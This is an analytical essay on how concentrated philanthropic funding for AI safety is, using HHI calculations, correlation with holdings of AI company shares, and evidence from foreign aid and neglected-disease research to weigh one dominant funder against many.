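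AI safety is especially exposed to the risk of several funders losing money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Eric Schmidt made much of his at Google, and both companies' parents now develop advanced AI. If much of that wealth is still in those companies' shares, a fall in the value of AI companies would affect Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences together.

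Counting Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences as one funder raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for 2025 only from 0.54 to 0.57, because Coefficient alone already accounted for 96% of the index's value. Including the OpenAI Foundation in the same group makes no difference, because it gave nothing that year.

How funders are grouped matters much more for 2026. Manifund's forecast implies that the effective number of funders will rise from 1.8 to 3.0, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview will give more. If Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are counted as one funder, the 2026 figure is only 2.0.

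Counting them as one donor overstates concentration, because their fortunes wouldn't rise and fall exactly together and some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. It is more realistic to treat them as partly linked. If all donors' giving is equally volatile, a link between two of them adds 2 × *r* × *a* × *b* to the HHI, where *a* and *b* are their shares and *r* is the correlation between their giving, from 0 for independent donors to 1 for perfectly linked ones. When *r* is 1, the increase is the same as if the two donors had merged.

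For Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the HHI from 0.33 to 0.40 and reduce the effective number from 3.0 to 2.5. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has a long enough record of their giving to estimate the real correlation.

New donors could worsen this problem if, as TNW expects, they hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If ten such donors each gave $50M a year on top of Manifund's forecast for 2026, the field would have much more money, but it might not be any safer from a crash in AI shares. The effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 4.8 if the new donors were counted separately, but fall to 1.7 if they were counted as a single funder together with Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

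The harm from such a crash would depend partly on its cause. If share prices fell because AI progress had stalled, there might be less need for urgent safety work, whereas a fall caused by a serious accident would reduce the field's funding when it needed more.

Neglected-disease research may be better protected than its HHI implies, because the Gates Foundation's money comes from two fortunes, one made at Microsoft and the other at Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. If each had supplied half of the foundation's 2023 spending on this research, the philanthropic HHI would be 0.36 when calculated by original donor, instead of 0.71 by grantmaker. The true split is unknown, and a stock market crash would shrink both fortunes.

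Shares in AI companies could also influence which work donors are willing to fund. A donor with a large stake in an AI company would lose money if a campaign for strict AI laws reduced the company's value. Some donors would fund the campaign anyway, but its organisers can't rely on that. Competition authorities have a similar concern about companies that own part of a rival. Such a company may compete less aggressively because it shares in the rival's losses, even if it doesn't control the rival's decisions.

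Groups that criticise AI companies might have to rule out the OpenAI Foundation as a funder. Without it, Coefficient's share of the 2026 forecast rises from 54% to 62%, and the effective number of funders falls from 3.0 to 2.4.

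## Whether few funders are worse than many

A large funder can do harm by leaving, as MacArthur did. While it stays, it might also do harm by narrowing the range of ideas that get money, or do good by sparing recipients the work of dealing with many donors. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI safety. The largest body of evidence comes from foreign aid, where researchers have mostly worried about too many donors.

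### Why aid agencies worry about crowding

Aid is fragmented when many donors work in the same country, each with a small share of the money. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption* (2021) lists the usual complaints: donors coordinate badly, duplicate each other's programmes, supervise projects too loosely and choose worse projects because they are competing. Donors agreed to coordinate better in the Paris Declaration of 2005, but the average number of donors per country rose from 20 in 2004 to 30 in 2013, according to *Harmony or Cacophony* (2024), a study of aid in 152 countries.

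One possible harm of having many donors is that they hire away a government's best staff. *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2004) models a donor that can hire government administrators to run its own projects. Losing a good administrator hurts other projects in the country, so a donor with a large share of those projects has more reason not to hire one away.

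Suppose that hiring one official away from a ministry adds $30,000 to the value of a donor's project but costs the country's other projects $100,000. A donor that pays for 10% of those other projects loses $10,000 on them, so it still gains by hiring. A donor that pays for half of them would lose $50,000, so it leaves the official in the ministry.

Knack and Rahman tested the model using an index of bureaucratic quality for 1982 to 2001. Declines in quality were associated with more fragmented aid and with a smaller share of aid from multilateral agencies, which the economists assumed would care more about other donors' projects.

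These are correlations across countries, and the cause could run the other way. A donor that distrusts a weak ministry may set up its own small project instead of paying into a shared budget. The result also may not hold for later years. According to *Harmony or Cacophony*, Gehring and colleagues (2017) used a more recent sample and did not confirm the harm to bureaucratic quality. They found that fragmentation was associated with slower economic growth but had a positive effect in education.

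Evidence from within one country is less affected by this problem. In research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, Wright, Child and Xiao used records of individual aid projects in Afghanistan. They found that aid from a single donor could significantly reduce corruption, while aid split among several donors could make it easier. The pattern appeared to involve infrastructure and physical goods, which are prone to waste and theft.

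Donors may also keep their promises less often when a recipient has many donors. Devpolicy's *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable* (2014) describes a Kiel Institute for the World Economy working paper on the gap between planned and actual aid. In the paper, three economists argue that a broken plan does less harm to a donor's reputation when there are many others. But Gutting and Steinwand found in *Donor Fragmentation, Aid Shocks, and Violent Political Conflict* (2017) that having more donors made countries less exposed to sudden falls in aid.

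Both findings can be true, because total funding can be steady even if each funder's giving is erratic. If funders' giving varies independently and by the same percentage, the total varies by that percentage multiplied by the square root of the HHI. If each funder's giving typically varies by 20%, AI safety's total would vary by 14.7% at its 2025 HHI of 0.54 and by 11.5% at the 0.33 forecast for 2026. Each funder's variation would have to rise from 20% to about 26% to cancel that improvement.

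### Where more donors seem to help

Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism*, argued that donors with different perspectives can help a country choose better health policies. They expected countries with a moderate number of donors to do better than those with few or many, and found support for this in data on health aid and child survival in 110 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2010. Their statistical technique, the generalised method of moments, can allow for the possibility that poor health attracts donors.

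*Cross-Country Analysis on Donor Proliferation*, which covers 139 countries from 1995 to 2010, reports no statistically significant relationship between the number of health donors and health outcomes. This doesn't necessarily contradict Han and Koenig-Archibugi, because testing only for a steady rise or fall can miss a benefit that rises and then disappears.

The results also depend on whether researchers compare countries or places within them. *Harmony or Cacophony* reports that child mortality fell more in countries with more health donors. But within Sierra Leone and Nigeria, it fell more slowly in the districts and states with more health donors. National officials may be better able to choose among donors' ideas, while a local clinic has to cope with all their projects. It is also possible that donors went to the places where progress was hardest.

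A 2010 survey of 4,100 Nigerian civil servants gives some support to the first explanation. The share of staff at federal medical centres who reported a lack of good contractors was under 20% in states with three health donors and 30% in states with eight. Staff in states with more donors also reported more pressure to move projects elsewhere.

However, answers to only three of the twelve questions had a statistically significant relationship with the number of health donors. The third relationship ran the other way, since staff in places with more donors were less likely to say they had no control over their organisation. For aid meant to improve government itself, answers to five questions had a significant relationship with the number of donors, and on all five, staff reported fewer problems in states with more donors.

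The best evidence for having many donors comes from democracy aid. In *More donors, more democracy*, Ziaja (2017) studied 133 countries from 1994 to 2013, using three-year averages. He counted the donors that gave each country more than $100,000 a year for government and civil society, and compared that number with the country's democracy score in the next three-year period. He controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends, the amount of aid, income, population and civil conflict. Each extra donor was associated with a democracy score about 1 point higher on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.5).

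Donors might have chosen countries that were about to become more democratic, so Ziaja looked for something that affects the number of donors but has no direct effect on the recipient's politics. He used the share of women in each donor country's parliament, because parliaments with more women tend to support more democracy aid. He combined it with how often the donor had given such aid to the recipient. When he used only the differences in donor numbers that this measure predicts, he found that each extra donor raised the democracy score by about 2.7 points, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.0. The number of donors giving economic aid had no clear effect.

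The estimate of 2.7 points may be too high. It implies that Ghana would have scored 58 instead of 90 if it had had 11 democracy donors instead of 22, whereas the simpler estimate implies a fall of only about 11 points. Ziaja defends the estimate by arguing that the method measures a local effect, which applies to donors whose decisions respond to changes in their parliaments and needn't apply to every donor.

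He attributes the benefit to donors backing different groups when nobody has a reliable blueprint for building a democracy. Several Nordic countries emphasise human rights, Japan community participation and Spain women's organisations, so a local group that doesn't suit one donor may suit another. The journal version, Ziaja (2020), calls this a "marketplace for idea support".

### Which findings could apply to research

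Research resembles democracy aid in that nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. Ziaja argues that variety matters less for immunisation, primary education and roads, where the solution is usually known and the difficulty is in carrying it out. By that reasoning, AI safety and the search for new tuberculosis vaccines have more to gain from varied funders than polio eradication does, since polio vaccines already exist.

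The size of Ziaja's effect doesn't carry over to AI safety, which has no equivalent of a point on a democracy scale. His measure also gives a $100,000 donor the same weight as a $100M donor, so the finding supports adding funders with different ideas, which could happen without reducing Coefficient's share much.

The finding about hiring applies only in part. AI safety has no civil service for donors to weaken, but a new organisation may well hire its senior researchers from an existing one. A grantmaker that funds both has a reason to care about the existing organisation's loss, while a new donor that funds only the new organisation may not. The Afghan findings on corruption hardly apply, since safety research involves little construction or distribution of goods.

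Aid recipients are often less dependent on one donor than AI safety is. *Trends In The Alignment And Harmonization Of Reproductive, Maternal, Newborn, And Child Health Funding* reports that recipient countries had an average of 15.4 donors for this kind of aid in a given year between 2008 and 2013. Mozambique had more than 32. The average HHI was about 0.32, far below AI safety's 0.54 for 2025 but close to the 0.33 forecast for 2026.

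Staff at donor agencies already complained about fragmentation at that level. But a health ministry has to deal with most of the donors working in its country, while an AI safety charity can apply to two or three funders and ignore the rest. Ziaja makes a similar point about democracy aid, where the local groups that could receive money outnumber the donors. The administrative costs of fragmentation should therefore be lower in AI safety than in health aid with the same HHI.

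A simple calculation shows why a moderate number of funders could also suit research. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of rejecting a good project and a 5% chance of funding a harmful one, such as a study that would mainly help people misuse AI. If the funders decide independently, a good project goes unfunded only if all of them reject it, while a harmful project gets money if any of them accepts it.

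| Independent funders | Chance that a good project gets no money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 8 | almost 0% | 34% |

With three funders instead of one, nearly all the good projects get funded. Increasing the number from three to eight gets very few more of them funded, but more than doubles the chance that a harmful project gets money. These results are based on invented percentages. Funders who rely on the same advisers will also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens both effects.

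Only funders that can afford a project count in this calculation. All eight funders with 2025 figures in Manifund's table gave at least $1M that year, but only four gave $20M or more and only two gave $50M or more. Only Coefficient gave enough to pay for an organisation as large as Resolution. A researcher with a small project therefore had several possible funders in 2025, while the founder of a very large organisation had one.

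### The argument in neglected-disease research

Neglected-disease researchers have long disagreed about whether their main funders are too dominant. In 2017, Policy Cures Research warned about relying on the US government and the Gates Foundation. Jamie Bay Nishi, who led a coalition of nonprofits campaigning for global health research, replied that American funding was "setting the bar", Devex reported.

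The figures give her argument some support. The US government spent $1.5B of the $3.2B that went to this research in 2016. Relative to the size of its economy, it gave more than twice as much as Britain, the next largest government funder. At Britain's rate, it would have spent less than $750M, and the field would have lost at least 23% of its money. The US share would have fallen from 47% to 31% or less, so funding would have looked healthier by that measure even though scientists did less research.

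A dominant funder's preferences can still leave gaps. The United States spent 70% of its money on basic and early-stage research, and 14% on later trials and on studies of products already on the market. Samia Saad of the Gates Foundation was concerned that most American money was at the NIH, leaving too little for getting products past regulators and other obstacles.

It isn't clear that concentration caused this gap. If the NIH had spent less, there would have been fewer early discoveries, and other funders might not have paid for more trials. A large funder's money harms a field only if it draws scientists away from more valuable work or leads other funders to withdraw. Saad pointed instead to a growing pipeline of new products, which she expected to succeed within about five years. She worked for one of the field's two main funders, so she had a reason to favor this view, but companies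 probably wouldn't have paid for many of these products.

Funders can also change how recipients work. Ashley Birkett of PATH, which runs partnerships to develop new products, said funders were hiring their own staff to do some of the partnerships' work and making shorter, narrower grants. This made it harder to plan development from early research to a product patients could use. Funding for these partnerships had fallen by $29M, or 7%, to the lowest level the survey had recorded.

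Birkett was describing funders in general, and his organisation had an interest in larger and longer grants. But a partnership would find it hard to refuse such terms from the Gates Foundation, the partnerships' largest funder. A partnership with several equally large funders could more easily refuse one of them.

### Coefficient's reasons for wanting more funders

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety, has made the clearest case against concentrated funding in the field. In October 2025, it gave four reasons for other donors to enter: some good grants fall outside what Good Ventures will fund, policy groups need varied backers, other funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes, and the field has too little money.

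Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding. Adding grantmakers wouldn't solve this if they also depended on Good Ventures. A rejected group needs money from a different original donor, which is one reason Moskovitz's growing part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund matters.

Policy groups have a different problem, because the source of their money affects how politicians and the public see them. For this reason, Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money in a central fund. This gives a policy group more donors, but those donors don't necessarily judge it independently. If twenty donors follow the same adviser's recommendations, all twenty may reject a group that the adviser dislikes.

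Coefficient says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was having to catch up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had already been funding some of this work independently.

This is good evidence that a second funder can help, since funders rarely publicize their mistakes. But AISTOF gave about $15M in 2025, less than 4% of what Coefficient gave. A fund of that size can keep some neglected research going, but it can't make up the difference when the funder that provides most of the field's money is slow to act. Several medium-sized funders might have acted sooner than Coefficient did, or they might all have waited.

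The lack of money is a reason for more funding, but not specifically for more funders. If Coefficient had given twice as much in 2025 and other funders' giving had not changed, the field would have been much better funded, but Coefficient's share would have risen from 72% to 84%.

Coefficient adds that it can typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last ones it considers worth making. Coefficient has an obvious reason to make the offer sound attractive, and the estimate depends on its staff's judgement of which grants do the most good.

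Matching makes the range less surprising. Suppose a charity uses money *k* times as well as the recipient of Good Ventures' marginal grant, and will accept one more dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar from someone else. An outside dollar does *k* units of good directly. It also lets Good Ventures move a dollar from its marginal grant to the charity, which adds *k* − 1. The total is 2*k* − 1, so the charity would only have to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal recipient to yield the range of two to five.

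If the estimate is roughly right, it is evidence that concentration does harm, because in a field with several large, independent donors, someone would probably have funded these charities already.

### The case for one large funder

A large grantmaker can afford more expertise. If funders spend 2% of their giving on staff, one that gives $400M a year can employ 40 specialists at $200,000 each, while a funder that gives $6M can't afford a single specialist. Coefficient Giving, which has worked in the field for about a decade, says its team includes some of the world's leading experts on AI safety philanthropy.

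Small donors can get expert advice by sharing an adviser, so expertise doesn't require one donor to supply most of the money. More than twenty small donors already use Coefficient. Longview and AISTOF also advise donors independently, so the field can have several expert teams even if few donors employ their own.

A dominant funder can also pay for a large project with a single decision. Coefficient's $160M grant to Resolution was slightly more than the $157.2M that the other seven funders with available figures gave to the whole field in 2025. To raise that much, all seven would have had to agree and stop funding everything else in the field. But a dominant funder may still take a long time to decide, as the delay over technical safety shows. With several funders, whichever is convinced first can go ahead.

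Coordination is easier when one funder sees most of the field's proposals. It can notice that two groups are planning the same training course, or that a new institute would take half its staff from an existing one. In Knack and Rahman's model, such a funder also has a reason to avoid these problems, because it pays for most of the work that would suffer. In research, however, some duplication is useful. Two teams that test the same safety method separately can catch each other's errors, and a funder that tries too hard to avoid overlap might support only one of them.

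Having fewer funders also saves recipients time. Suppose each funder's application and reports take a charity 60 hours a year. A charity with five funders instead of one would spend an extra 240 hours a year. For 100 charities, that is 24,000 hours a year, or the work of about 13 full-time staff.

Donors who share a panel of evaluators, as at Lightcone Commons, could avoid much of this paperwork. But they also share the panel's blind spots, so a charity the panel rejects could still have no other funder to turn to.
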